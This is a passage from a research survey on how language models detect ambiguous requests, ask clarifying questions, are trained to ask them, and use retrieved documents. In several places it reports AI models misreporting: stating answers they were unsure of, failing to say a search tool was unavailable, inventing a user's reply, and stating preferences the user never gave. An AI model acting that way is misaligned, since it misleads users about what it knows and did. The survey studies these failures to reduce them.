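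When semantic entropy is computed by counting the answers with each meaning, ten samples that split six to four between two meanings have an entropy of −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Farquhar and colleagues at OATML tested 30 combinations of models and question sets. A wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 50% for chance.

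Semantic entropy can help detect an error, but it doesn't show which remedy would help. Suppose a user asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, and six samples name Sterling Holloway while four name Scarlett Johansson. Each name is right for one of the films. If the user specifies the 1967 film, the model might still name Holloway six times and give the same wrong name four times. The entropy is 0.67 in both cases, but the model should ask which film the user means in the first case and retrieve the answer in the second. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous question aleatoric and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge epistemic. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate the two.

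One way to separate them is to fix a reading and sample again. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a model write several clarified versions of a question, sample answers to each, and split the total entropy in two:

total entropy = entropy due to ambiguity + average entropy within a reading

If specifying the film makes all the samples agree, the average entropy within a reading is 0 and the whole 0.67 comes from ambiguity. If the samples still split six to four whichever film is specified, the ambiguity term is 0 and the model lacks the fact.

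Hou and colleagues tested this on 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-3.5 answering and GPT-4 writing the clarified versions. The ambiguity term ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for semantic entropy, which is little better than chance. The figure rose to 89.8% with the dataset's own human-written readings, so the main weakness was in generating the readings. The 1967 film will be missing from the list if the model never learned about it, and a clear question will be scored as ambiguous if the model lists an adaptation that doesn't exist, as some did in Baan and colleagues' experiments.

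In *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025) try another way to avoid mistaking a model's ignorance for ambiguity in the question. They repeatedly ask a model for every plausible answer, then train a small classifier on how often each answer recurs, assuming that rare answers are probably mistakes. With Llama 2 70B, this identified ambiguous questions with 62% to 71% accuracy on three test sets. Asking the same model directly whether a question was ambiguous did about as well as guessing.

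None of these signals measures what a particular user meant. A model may name Holloway in six of ten samples because more has been written about the older film, even though the user has just watched the new one. The share of samples is at best a starting estimate of the probability in the expected-value rule, and the conversation so far may give a better estimate.

### CLAM: judging the question's wording

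An early system, CLAM, avoids sampling altogether. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, built it on a version of GPT-3, and its name is short for "clarify if ambiguous". It works in four steps:

1. The model sees a few questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear, followed by the user's question. The probability it gives to the label "True" for "ambiguous" serves as the score.
2. If the score is low, the model answers. If it is high, the program adds a line stating that a clarifying question is necessary, and the model writes one.
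3. The user replies.
4. The model answers with the whole exchange in its input.

For the test, Kuhn and colleagues took 200 trivia questions and made an ambiguous version of each, for example by changing "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" to "Where in England was she born?" A second language model, which had seen the full question, played the user and replied to any clarifying questions. A correct answer scored 1, or 0.8 if the model had asked an unnecessary question first.

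| Method | Score with the penalty | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's default behaviour | 34.25 | 34.25 |
| An instruction to ask if the question is ambiguous | 37.50 | 37.50 |
| Always asking | 48.25 | 53.50 |
| CLAM | 54.40 | 54.75 |

CLAM leads always asking by 6.15 points, but by only 1.25 without the penalty for needless questions. Asking made the answers more accurate, and choosing when to ask mainly spared users needless questions. A wrong answer also scores no lower than a missing one, so the score can't show whether CLAM would avoid serious errors.

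A pronoun with nothing to refer to is easy to spot, but the snake question looks complete to anyone who has heard of only one film. Checking the question's wording can therefore miss the ambiguity, just as checking the model's answers can.

### CLAIM: combining the two signals

Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, published in August, use both the wording and the answers. Their procedure produces training examples without human labels:

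1. Five different language models each answer the user's request once.
2. Software groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy. A value of 0.45 or more suggests that the request needs clarifying. Four answers against one give 0.50, so a single dissenting model is enough.
3. Another model reads the request and judges whether it lacks essential information. If this judgment conflicts with the entropy, a further model decides.
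4. If the request needs clarifying, a model writes three candidate questions about different missing details and makes up a user's reply to each.
5. The five models answer again with each reply in view, and the procedure keeps the question that lowers the entropy most. If the models first split three to two (0.67) and then all agree (0), the question has gained 0.67.

The procedure can take up to 25 model calls per request, so Yang and colleagues ran it only in advance, to create about 10,000 training examples. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on these, ending with reinforcement learning, so that the trained model needs only one call to decide whether to ask or answer.

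The two signals often disagreed, and 52% of the training examples needed the deciding model in step 3. Still, on one test set, a model trained on both signals made the right decision 79.6% of the time before the reinforcement learning, compared with 74.6% for a model trained on entropy alone and 73.4% for one trained on the judgment alone. Choosing questions by their effect on entropy also raised the share that targeted the right missing detail from 43% to 55%.

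The table shows how often the finished model correctly decided whether to ask. ClariLM is an earlier method that used about 120,000 training examples.

| Test set | Requests that need clarifying | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | ClariLM | CLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 61.9% | 61.4% | 81.3% | 81.9% |
| IN3 | 88.0% | 78.7% | 89.7% | 87.0% |
| CLAMBER | 50.0% | 54.9% | 64.2% | 65.2% |

CLAIM roughly matches ClariLM with a twelfth of the examples. The second column is also the accuracy of a system that always asks. On IN3, that system would get 95 of the 108 requests right and CLAIM gets 94, so CLAIM's result there is less impressive than it looks. On CLAMBER, where the two kinds of request are equally common, CLAIM is wrong about a third of the time.

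Repeated samples from a single model tended to agree, and flagged only 34% of the IN3 requests. Five different models flagged 73%, closer to the true 88%, but they flagged too many requests in the other two sets, including 61% in CLAMBER. Different models have learned different facts, so some of their disagreement probably comes from missing knowledge. Step 5 could help detect this, because a user's reply won't settle a disagreement about a fact, but CLAIM uses that step only to choose among questions, not to reconsider whether to ask.

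Yang and colleagues scored the decisions and the questions, and had GPT-5 and human judges compare the systems' responses. They did not measure the accuracy of answers given after a user's reply, so their results do not show whether CLAIM reduces confabulation.

### What chat assistants do in practice

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, the largest of these studies of real conversations, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analysed 55,344 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they included 490 from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label what each turn did, such as clarifying, following up or correcting a misunderstanding. Its labels agreed reasonably well with human labels on a sample of 108 messages.

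The chatbots asked for clarification in about 2% of their turns, while their users clarified in 6%. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% when a person played the assistant. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

Shaikh and colleagues summarize the first result as models clarifying a third as often as humans, but this compares model assistants with human users. Human assistants in MultiWOZ clarified in only about 2% of their turns. The tasks differ too, since MultiWOZ consists of staged requests and WildChat ranges from code to cover letters. Frequent corrections are stronger evidence of a problem than the low rate of clarifying questions.

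Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In WildChat, 12% of first user turns showed signs of a misunderstanding, but after one such turn, the chance that the next turn would also show signs of one rose to 30%. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. An early misreading may cause later ones, although a hard or badly worded request could produce the same pattern.

Shaikh and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict problems in a conversation before they occur. They labeled each user message in WildChat conversations by what the user did next: built on the answer, corrected it, clarified something, or did none of these. The model predicted the label from the conversation up to that point, without seeing the assistant's reply. Its average score was 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, scored 0.51.

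The forecaster then helped to build a benchmark, RIFTS, with 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. Shaikh and colleagues kept messages for which the forecaster was both correct and most confident, in four groups of similar size:

| What the user was likely to do next | Example | Response that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Build on the answer | A request for a blog name of up to five characters | A follow-up question |
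| Correct the answer | "I need to remove a heart" | A clarifying question |
| Clarify something | "What causes tailbone pain?" | A clarifying question |
| None of these | A request to convert one programming data type to another | No question |

Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 23.2% of the time on average. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and about 2% of the time when one was. Since 139 of the 578 test messages needed no question, a model that never asked would score 24%, so the average reflects models that almost never ask.

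Shaikh and colleagues then let the forecaster choose an extra instruction for Llama 3.1 8B, telling it to clarify or follow up when the forecast called for it. This raised the model's score to 54.5%. The test set favours this approach, because it was selected by another forecaster built with the same method, though trained on different messages. The benchmark also checks only whether the model asked, so a list of common causes would count as a failure even if it would help someone with tailbone pain more than a question.

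The models in this test date from early 2025 or before, and later ones ask more in some situations. The five open-weight models that Sadi and colleagues tested in 2026 asked for clarification or refused to answer about a third of the time when a question left out what it referred to. That is much more than 2%, but the gap in those questions was obvious, while many RIFTS messages look complete. Choosing when to ask is still harder than asking more often. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on CLAMBER, the much larger Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1 decided correctly only 58% of the time without special training.

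### Stating an assumption or answering every reading

Instead of asking, an assistant can state its assumption ("If you mean the train, ...") or answer each reading of the question in turn. Either approach avoids one kind of confabulation, which is implying that the user specified something she didn't. Any facts in the answer, such as a deadline, still need support.

The value of a stated assumption depends on whether the user notices when it is wrong. Suppose the user in the worked example notices with probability *s*, and that having to correct the model reduces the value by 0.2, the same as having to answer a question. The stated assumption is then worth *s* − 0.38. If she never notices, it is no better than a silent guess, and if she always does, it is worth 0.62. It is better than asking when she notices more than 88% of the time.

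| Response | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|
| Silent guess | −0.38 |
| Abstaining | 0 |
| Clarifying question | 0.50 |
| Stated assumption | −0.38 to 0.62, depending on whether the user notices an error |
| Answers to both readings | 0.70, minus the effort of reading the extra answer |

Answering both readings is better than asking here if the burden of reading the extra text is less than 0.2. That is plausible for two deadlines but not for ten films or two long reports. If the user always notices when a stated assumption is wrong, the burden would have to be less than 0.08 for answering both to be better than stating an assumption. Answering both also requires the model to get two answers right. If each is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 19%, although the user may rely on only one of them.

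Hou and colleagues provide some evidence for answering several readings of an ambiguous question. They treated one accepted answer to each question as the one the user wanted, and checked whether it appeared among the model's answers to the clarified versions. That answer appeared more often as the number of versions grew, but the gain was smaller on AmbigQA, where the ambiguities are subtle, than on instructions written to be plainly ambiguous. The test did not measure whether a user could find the right answer in the list or how many of the other answers were wrong.

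Both alternatives work best when the user can easily ignore or correct a wrong answer. If the traveller writes "cancel my booking" and the assistant can cancel bookings itself, it should ask which booking she means before acting, because she may not be able to get the room back.

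## How to write clarifying questions and train models to ask them

The wording of a clarifying question limits how much the reply can help. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives an example from a company's accounts. A user asks for the operating loss carryforward (past losses that the company can set against later profits), but the table lists different amounts for 2018 and 2019. One model asks, "Could you provide more context?" The user just repeats that the question is about the operating loss carryforward, and the model gives a wrong figure that combines the two years. Another model asks, "Which period are you asking about?" The user replies that they mean the end of 2019, and the model gives the right figure.

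### What makes a question useful

The question about the period identifies the trouble source, the missing year. The answer depends on the user's reply, which she can give because she knows which year she has in mind. The request for more context leaves her to work out what information is missing.

The example somewhat exaggerates the contrast. A language model played the user, with instructions to push back on vague questions and reveal only the detail the assistant asked for. A person might have volunteered the year.

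A clarifying question can also be specific and still miss the ambiguity. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) uses the example "Who is the highest paid football player?", where "football" could mean soccer or American football. The paper's poster compares two clarifying questions. If the assistant asks which sport the user means, it can answer Cristiano Ronaldo for one user and the quarterback Joe Burrow for another. If it asks whether the user has a particular time period in mind, the question is on topic and easy to answer, but the reply "Currently" doesn't settle which sport the user means. The assistant then names Ronaldo to someone who may have meant American football.

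Some users can't answer a clarifying question even when it asks about the right detail. Someone who wants "original" essays might mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let Me Clarify* that people may not be able to say which they mean until they see how a system applies the word. Choosing between concrete alternatives is easier than answering "What do you mean by original?", but it can also steer users towards the options listed, so it helps to let them give a different answer.

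Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-CQ*, compared several ways of writing clarifying questions for web searches. In the most successful, GPT-4 wrote candidate questions at three levels of randomness, scored each for relevance and for how well it would clarify the user's intent, and kept the ten best. Three GPT-4o judges, one strict, one typical and one lenient, then rated the questions from 1 to 10 on seven criteria:

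- clarification (whether the question seeks the missing information)
- relevance to the topic
- specificity
- usefulness (how much a reply should improve the system's response)
- clarity of wording
- complexity
- overall quality

The selected questions averaged 8.4 for usefulness, and human-written questions averaged 4.2. Questions GPT-4 wrote from a single fixed prompt averaged only about 4.6, so the gain probably came from generating several candidates and choosing among them. Language models may favour text like their own, but crowdworkers who ranked 1,000 of the questions also put the selected ones first and the human-written ones last.

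The form of the questions may explain much of the difference:

| Who wrote the questions | Average length | US school grade needed to read them | Yes/no | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.7 words | 5th | 81% | 10% |
| GPT-4, single prompt | 10.7 words | 7th | 70% | 22% |
| GPT-4, best of several candidates | 15.7 words | 9th | 23% | 73% |
| GPT-4, working from a list of subtopics | 23.5 words | 14th (college) | 18% | 73% |

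If a request has three equally likely meanings, a yes/no question about one of them identifies the right one only a third of the time. A question that lists all three identifies it every time but takes longer to read. The questions based on subtopics did well on specificity but were the hardest to read. In the judges' ratings, overall quality correlated more strongly with usefulness (rank correlation 0.90) than with specificity (0.73).

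Siro and colleagues also tested whether better questions improved a later search. They added the question and a simulated reply to the original query and scored the first ten results from 0 to 1, giving more credit for relevant documents near the top. With a ranking system based on Llama 3.1, the score was 0.704 for the selected questions, 0.693 for those from a single prompt and 0.622 for the human ones. With a standard keyword search, the scores were 0.298, 0.276 and 0.280, in the same order. GPT-4's two sets of questions therefore differed greatly in rated usefulness but only slightly in search scores. None of the set-ups they describe searched with the original query alone, so we can't tell from this test how much asking a question helped.

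In another test, models wrote clarifying questions for people asking whether official rules applied to them, such as whether they were eligible for a benefit. The judges rated GPT-5.1's questions 9.15 for usefulness and human ones 6.92. But the models never saw the rules, so they could only guess which conditions mattered, and Siro and colleagues did not check whether the replies led to correct decisions. They measured question quality and document ranking, so their results do not show whether better questions reduce wrong or unsupported answers.

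### Why ordinary preference training discourages questions

Chat models learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads a conversation, compares two or more next replies and marks the best. Training then makes the model more likely to write replies of that kind. The rater usually judges only the next reply, without seeing how the conversation would continue.

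A clarifying question looks unfinished next to a complete answer. A rater who shares the answer's unstated assumption also has no reason to mark the answer down. If six of ten raters take "football" to mean soccer, those six will see "Cristiano Ronaldo" as a full and correct answer, and a majority vote will reward the guess.

Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a likely reason that models rarely ask clarifying questions, but they did not study the ratings that AI companies collect. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites supporting evidence from Shaikh and colleagues, who found that models asked fewer follow-up questions as RLHF training went on.

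### Scoring a question by what happens next

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is to judge a reply after the conversation has continued. Their procedure relies on a user simulator, a language model that plays the user:

1. Take a question with several accepted answers, and create one simulated user for each answer.
2. Have the model write several candidate replies, including direct answers and clarifying questions.
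3. Let each simulated user reply to each clarifying question, then have the model answer that user.
4. Score a clarifying question by the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. Score a direct answer by the share of users who expected it.
5. Train the model to prefer the reply with the higher score. If a direct answer and a question tie, prefer the direct answer.

The method rewards a question only when the model can use the reply. Suppose one user means soccer and the other American football. Answering "Cristiano Ronaldo" without asking satisfies one of them and scores 0.5. Asking about the time period also scores 0.5, and the method chooses the direct answer when scores are tied. Asking about the sport scores 1 if the model knows both answers. If it knows only the soccer answer, asking about the sport scores 0.5, and the method again chooses the direct answer.

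Only the tie rule protects against over-asking, which means asking when the user would be better off with an immediate answer. A question that helps one user in ten beats a direct answer, even though the other nine have to go through an extra exchange. Each accepted answer also counts equally, however few people have that reading in mind. The expected-value rule would account for both the burden of the extra exchange and the probability of each reading.

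Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA. Their measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of a system's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of accepted answers that the system gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Compared with training on single-reply preferences, the new method improved F1 by 4% to 5% and decisions about whether to ask by 3%. To prevent the user simulator from giving answers away, Zhang and colleagues counted an exchange as a failure if the simulated user's reply contained the expected answer. The experiment measured accuracy but not unsupported claims.

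STaR-GATE, an earlier method, trains on whole conversations about personal preferences. A user might ask for a pasta recipe without mentioning that he is vegetarian. GPT-4 writes an ideal response using a description of the user. The model in training, which isn't given the description, has ten short conversations with a simulated user about the same request. Andukuri and colleagues keep the conversation that makes the ideal response most probable, train the model on it and repeat. After two rounds, the trained model's final response was preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

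Andukuri and colleagues warned that a model trained only on good questions may keep asking and forget how to answer. To prevent this, they ended each training conversation with a response from the previous version of the model, so that training covered both asking and answering.

In another version, the model was trained on GPT-4's ideal responses instead, and it began to hallucinate. GPT-4 had access to the user's description, so its responses could include preferences that the user never mentioned in the conversation. Training on them probably taught the model to state such details without asking. That is confabulation in this report's sense, but the main result measures which responses were preferred and doesn't count unsupported claims.

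### CIGAsk: separate rewards for when and how to ask

STaR-GATE selects whole conversations, so it can keep a pointless question if the conversation went well. CIGAsk, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, scores each question separately, and its reward has three parts.

The answer score is the F1 overlap between the words of the model's final answer and those of the reference answer. For example, a five-word answer that shares three words with a four-word reference has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.67.

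The reward for how the model asks is counterfactual information gain, the "CIG" in the name. It measures how much the user's reply helps a separate, frozen copy of the model to predict the correct answer:

IG = log *P*(correct answer, with the user's reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without the reply)

Li and colleagues limit this value to between −0.5 and 2.0 nats and multiply it by 0.3. Training never changes the frozen copy, so the measure stays the same while the model in training changes.

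The reward for when to ask, the asymmetric ambiguity bonus, depends on whether the training data label the question as ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

A model that answers a clear question directly gets no bonus, so it can't earn one simply by staying silent.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the frozen copy gives the correct carryforward a probability of 0.20 before any reply. After the user says "2019", the probability is 0.80. The gain is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, and the reward for the question is 0.3 × 1.39 = 0.42. After a request for more context, the probability rises only to 0.22, so that question earns 0.3 × ln(1.1) = 0.03. Five attempts at the same problem might then score as follows:

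| Attempt | Answer score | Bonus | Total at the end | Reward for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which year, answers correctly | 1 | +0.3 | 1.3 | 0.42 |
| Asks which year, then misreads the table | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Asks for more context, answers wrongly | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Guesses the year correctly | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | none |
| Guesses the year wrongly | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | none |

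Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely:

1. The model learns the format from about 1,300 example conversations.
2. It makes five attempts at each training problem and can ask up to three questions in each. GPT-4o plays the user and knows what the user meant.
3. The program compares each attempt's total at the end with the average for the five, and applies the result to everything the model wrote in that attempt.
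4. It separately compares the rewards for individual questions, and applies each result only at the point where the model asked.
5. The program updates the model and moves on to new problems, for up to 300 steps.

In the example, the average total is 0.46. The second attempt falls below that, but asking for the year still receives net credit because that question scored higher than the average question. The correct guess totals 0.7, which is above average, so training reinforces it slightly. The penalty for not asking reduces the reward for lucky guesses but does not eliminate it.

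Li and colleagues' main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, about 16% of them ambiguous. Qwen2.5 7B scored an F1 of 0.312 when it answered directly. A prompt that made it always ask a clarifying question first lowered F1 to 0.177. A prompt that let the model choose whether to ask raised F1 to 0.481, but the model asked more often about clear questions (41%) than ambiguous ones (33%). Training on the example conversations alone raised F1 to 0.581, but the model never asked for clarification. Full CIGAsk training raised it to 0.795.

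Removing parts of the method changed the results in different ways:

| Version | F1 | F1 after asking | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No bonus for when to ask | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| No reward for how to ask | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

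Without the bonus, the model rarely asked, and about twice as many of its attempts to clarify failed. Sometimes it only restated the request, and other times it wrote a question and then made up a plausible answer instead of waiting for the user, which is itself a confabulation. Without the reward for how to ask, the model still asked often but made less use of the replies. Removing this reward from the training of a 3-billion-parameter model cut its F1 after asking almost to zero.

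The frozen copy also appears to matter. When the model in training scored its own questions, F1 dropped to 0.607.

The exact size of these effects is uncertain because every figure comes from a single training run. F1 was 0.736 with no bonus, 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3 and 0.703 with 0.5. Either the method needs a carefully chosen bonus, or chance differences between runs are nearly as large as some of the reported gains.

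CIGAsk also depends on a simulated user who replies sensibly. Replacing GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter simulator left F1 at 0.783. With a 3-billion-parameter simulator, F1 fell to 0.677, and the simulator's replies matched the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases Li and colleagues checked. The method needs ambiguity labels during training but not afterwards. Li and colleagues have not tested it on models above 9 billion parameters. They measured accuracy and how often the model asked questions, but not unsupported claims.

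### Too many questions, or too few

F1 does not measure the user's effort, so a model can score well while asking many unnecessary questions. If 160 of 1,000 PACIFIC questions are ambiguous, the full version of CIGAsk asks for clarification on roughly 140 of those and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its requests for clarification are unnecessary. The same training applied to Gemma 2 9B gave a slightly lower F1 of 0.774, but the model asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. With the same mix of questions, about one in six of its requests would be unnecessary. Most users would probably prefer the Gemma model.

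The 0.3 penalty for a needless question may be too small, because the information in the reply to a single question can add up to 0.6 to the reward. The model can therefore still get a net reward for asking about a clear request if the reply helps the frozen copy enough.

Li and colleagues also tested for over-asking on two sets of general questions not used in CIGAsk's training. The Qwen model asked for clarification on 5.6% of questions from TriviaQA and 9.4% from Natural Questions, which they take as a sign of restraint. But annotators for AmbigQA, which draws on the same search queries as Natural Questions, judged more than half of its questions ambiguous. The low rate may partly reflect clarifying questions that the model should have asked but didn't.

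Khebour and Krishnaswamy limit over-asking by penalizing each question in their shopping game. In November 2026 they compared several ways to train Qwen2.5 7B for the game, using 2,483 test cases. One method imitates a program that always asks the question that best narrows the list. Two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and ArCHer, start from the imitation-trained model and learn from the game's score. BACE, their small decision module, leaves the imitation-trained model unchanged and learns whether to use the question or the answer that this model proposes.

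| Training | Ambiguous cases answered wrongly without asking | Average score | Right number of questions when three or more were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 0.486 | 6% |
| Imitation | 0% | 0.938 | 67% |
| GRPO | 0% | 0.926 | 35% |
| ArCHer | 0% | 0.918 | 34% |
| BACE | about 0% | 0.940 | 83% |

Khebour and Krishnaswamy call the first measure "hallucinated certainty". It comes closer to counting unsupported answers than the other outcomes in these training studies, but it leaves out lucky guesses, which were about another 22% of ambiguous cases for the untrained model.

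All four kinds of training almost eliminated unsupported choices and needless questions, partly because a clear request comes with only one item on the list.

The training methods differed mainly in when they stopped asking. GRPO and ArCHer often answered too soon. This form of GRPO gives useful and redundant questions in the same attempt the same credit, a problem CIGAsk addresses by rewarding each question separately. BACE did best on the hardest cases, but there were only 48, and its overall score was almost the same as imitation's. BACE's advantage is that its added module learns from the outcome of each game, whereas imitation needs the best action at every step.

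The model needed much less data to learn when to ask than to learn to identify the right item. After imitation training on 150 cases, it almost always asked when it should, but on a sample of cases that needed at least two questions, it identified the right item only 33% of the time. That rose to 71% with about 11,000 training cases and 88% with about 30,000, many of which Khebour and Krishnaswamy had constructed to require several questions.

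In an open-ended task, more details are missing than any user would want to supply. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with image generation in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They started from detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant, Qwen3 8B, asked a simulated user one question for each missing detail, without knowing how many there were, and then wrote a full description. Its reward was the share of missing details that this description recovered. Training compared 32 attempts at each request, so a detail that the assistant could guess in every attempt gave none of them an advantage.

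On 78 new descriptions, training raised the share of recovered details from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without asking questions, the untrained assistant recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so the improvement came from asking questions rather than guessing better.

The fixed number of questions prevented endless asking during training, but it also meant that the assistant never learned when to stop. When it could choose, it stopped too early, and the average share of details it recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points across the test conditions. Training with simulated users who lost patience did not help. In tests with impatient users and a fixed number of questions, the assistant trained this way recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the one trained with patient users.

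Pranav M R and colleagues ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 rounds. Participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they wanted.

| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
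| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant asked longer questions, and people gave longer answers. When the number of questions is fixed, training probably favours fitting more into each one, so counting questions alone understates the user's work. People still finished sooner and got slightly better images, though the gain in similarity was small for both assistants.

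Both results measure how well the assistant worked out what the user wanted. The reward did not penalize invented details, so an assistant could fill the remaining gaps with guesses. A wrong guess in an image may be easy to spot and harmless, but an assistant that learned the same habit for travel bookings could still make up a cancellation deadline after asking all the right questions.

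## How to supply retrieved context, and how much it helps

Once the traveller has said she means the hotel deadline, the assistant still has to find it. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of retrieval systems, describes the basic design of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches only once, before the model begins to answer.

Suppose the traveller booked the Harbour Hotel at its saver rate, and the company's files include these passages:

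| Passage | Content |
|---|---|
| A | Harbour Hotel, flexible rate: free cancellation until 6 pm on the day before arrival |
| B | Harbour Hotel, saver rate: free cancellation until 14 days before arrival |
| C | Train tickets: free cancellation until 24 hours before departure |
| D | The traveller's booking: Harbour Hotel, saver rate, arriving 20 June |

She can cancel until 6 June. The assistant needs both B and D to work that out.

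### From the conversation to a checked answer

The first step is to turn the conversation into a search query. The traveller's last message, "I meant the hotel", would be useless as a query because it doesn't mention cancelling. A language model can rewrite the exchange as a self-contained query, such as "Harbour Hotel cancellation deadline refund". But the rewrite may keep an assumption she has already rejected, such as "before departure", or add one she never made, such as "flexible rate". The search then returns convincing text about the wrong thing. Mishra and colleagues point out that the basic design can't recover from this, because it never revises the query after seeing the results.

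Next, the software ranks the passages. In a common method called dense retrieval, a model converts the query and each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software keeps the *k* passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. A passage can be close in meaning to the query without answering it. Passages A and B differ by only a few words, so they score almost the same, and if *k* is 1 the language model may receive only the flexible rate. Passage D may rank low because it doesn't mention cancellation, although it is the only one that shows which rate she booked.

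A system that can search repeatedly could look up the booking first, find the saver rate in it, and then search for the saver terms. Mishra and colleagues describe this as a loop over a working memory *M*, which starts with the user's question:

- After a search, the system adds the retrieved text to *M*.
- After a reasoning step, it adds the model's conclusion to *M*.
- When the model decides to stop, or reaches a set limit, it writes the answer from *M*.

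Storing conclusions alongside evidence lets an early mistake spread. If the model wrongly concludes that the traveller has the flexible rate, its next search will find passage A, which will seem to confirm the mistake. A model that decides when to search must also recognize when it lacks the answer. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 had confidently stated answers it was unsure of in "a surprising number of cases".

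The software then places the passages in the model's input. Including more passages raises the chance that the right one is there, but also the chance that the model will fail to use it. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that models often fail to use relevant text in the middle of a long input, an effect called "lost in the middle".

The input also needs instructions, such as to answer only from the passages, cite one for each statement, and say so if none gives the deadline. Without that last instruction, a model that receives only A and C may give one of their deadlines. Even with it, the model may give a typical figure from its training. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HALLUHARD* that tests of whether a model keeps to supplied text partly measure how well it follows instructions.

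Sometimes search doesn't work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that measures how often a model's final message fails to acknowledge that the search tool was unavailable for a task that would normally require it. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this acknowledgment ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra.

The last step is to split the answer into claims and compare each one with the passage it cites. Suppose the assistant wrongly gives the deadline as 6 pm on the day before arrival. The check will catch the error if the assistant cites passage B, but not if it cites passage A, which does contain that deadline. Checking citations therefore can't catch a mistake made earlier, when the software wrote the query or ranked the passages.

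A checker can also make mistakes if it is given too little of a source. Fan and colleagues criticize a widely used checker, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), for relying on the short extracts in Google's search results. SAFE may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table further down the page, or accept a false one because the extract is ambiguous.

Small error rates add up over these steps. If the query, the ranking, the reading and the citation are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four will be right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

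### Prompts that add no text

An easier approach is to supply no documents and ask the model to recall what it knows about the subject, or to name a source, before it answers. This can only draw on what the model learned in training. It might help with a fact the model knows but applies inconsistently, though it can't supply the terms of a hotel booking the model has never seen.

Kim and colleagues did not test recall prompts specifically, but they measured what a change of wording can do. They asked each question in 30 paraphrases and compared the probability of the correct answer *A* under each paraphrase *V* with its probability under the original question *Q*:

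Δ*I* = log *P*(*A* | *V*) − log *P*(*A* | *Q*)

This has the same form as the information gain that CIGAsk uses to reward clarifying questions. The values centred near zero, so the paraphrases were not giving away the answers. They still occasionally led a model to answer correctly a question it had first got wrong. Among the questions that at least one paraphrase corrected, Gemma 3 12B typically answered correctly on only 17% of paraphrases and Llama 3.1 8B on 13%. Someone who tried a single paraphrase would usually get another wrong answer, and someone who tried all 30 would not know which few answers were correct.

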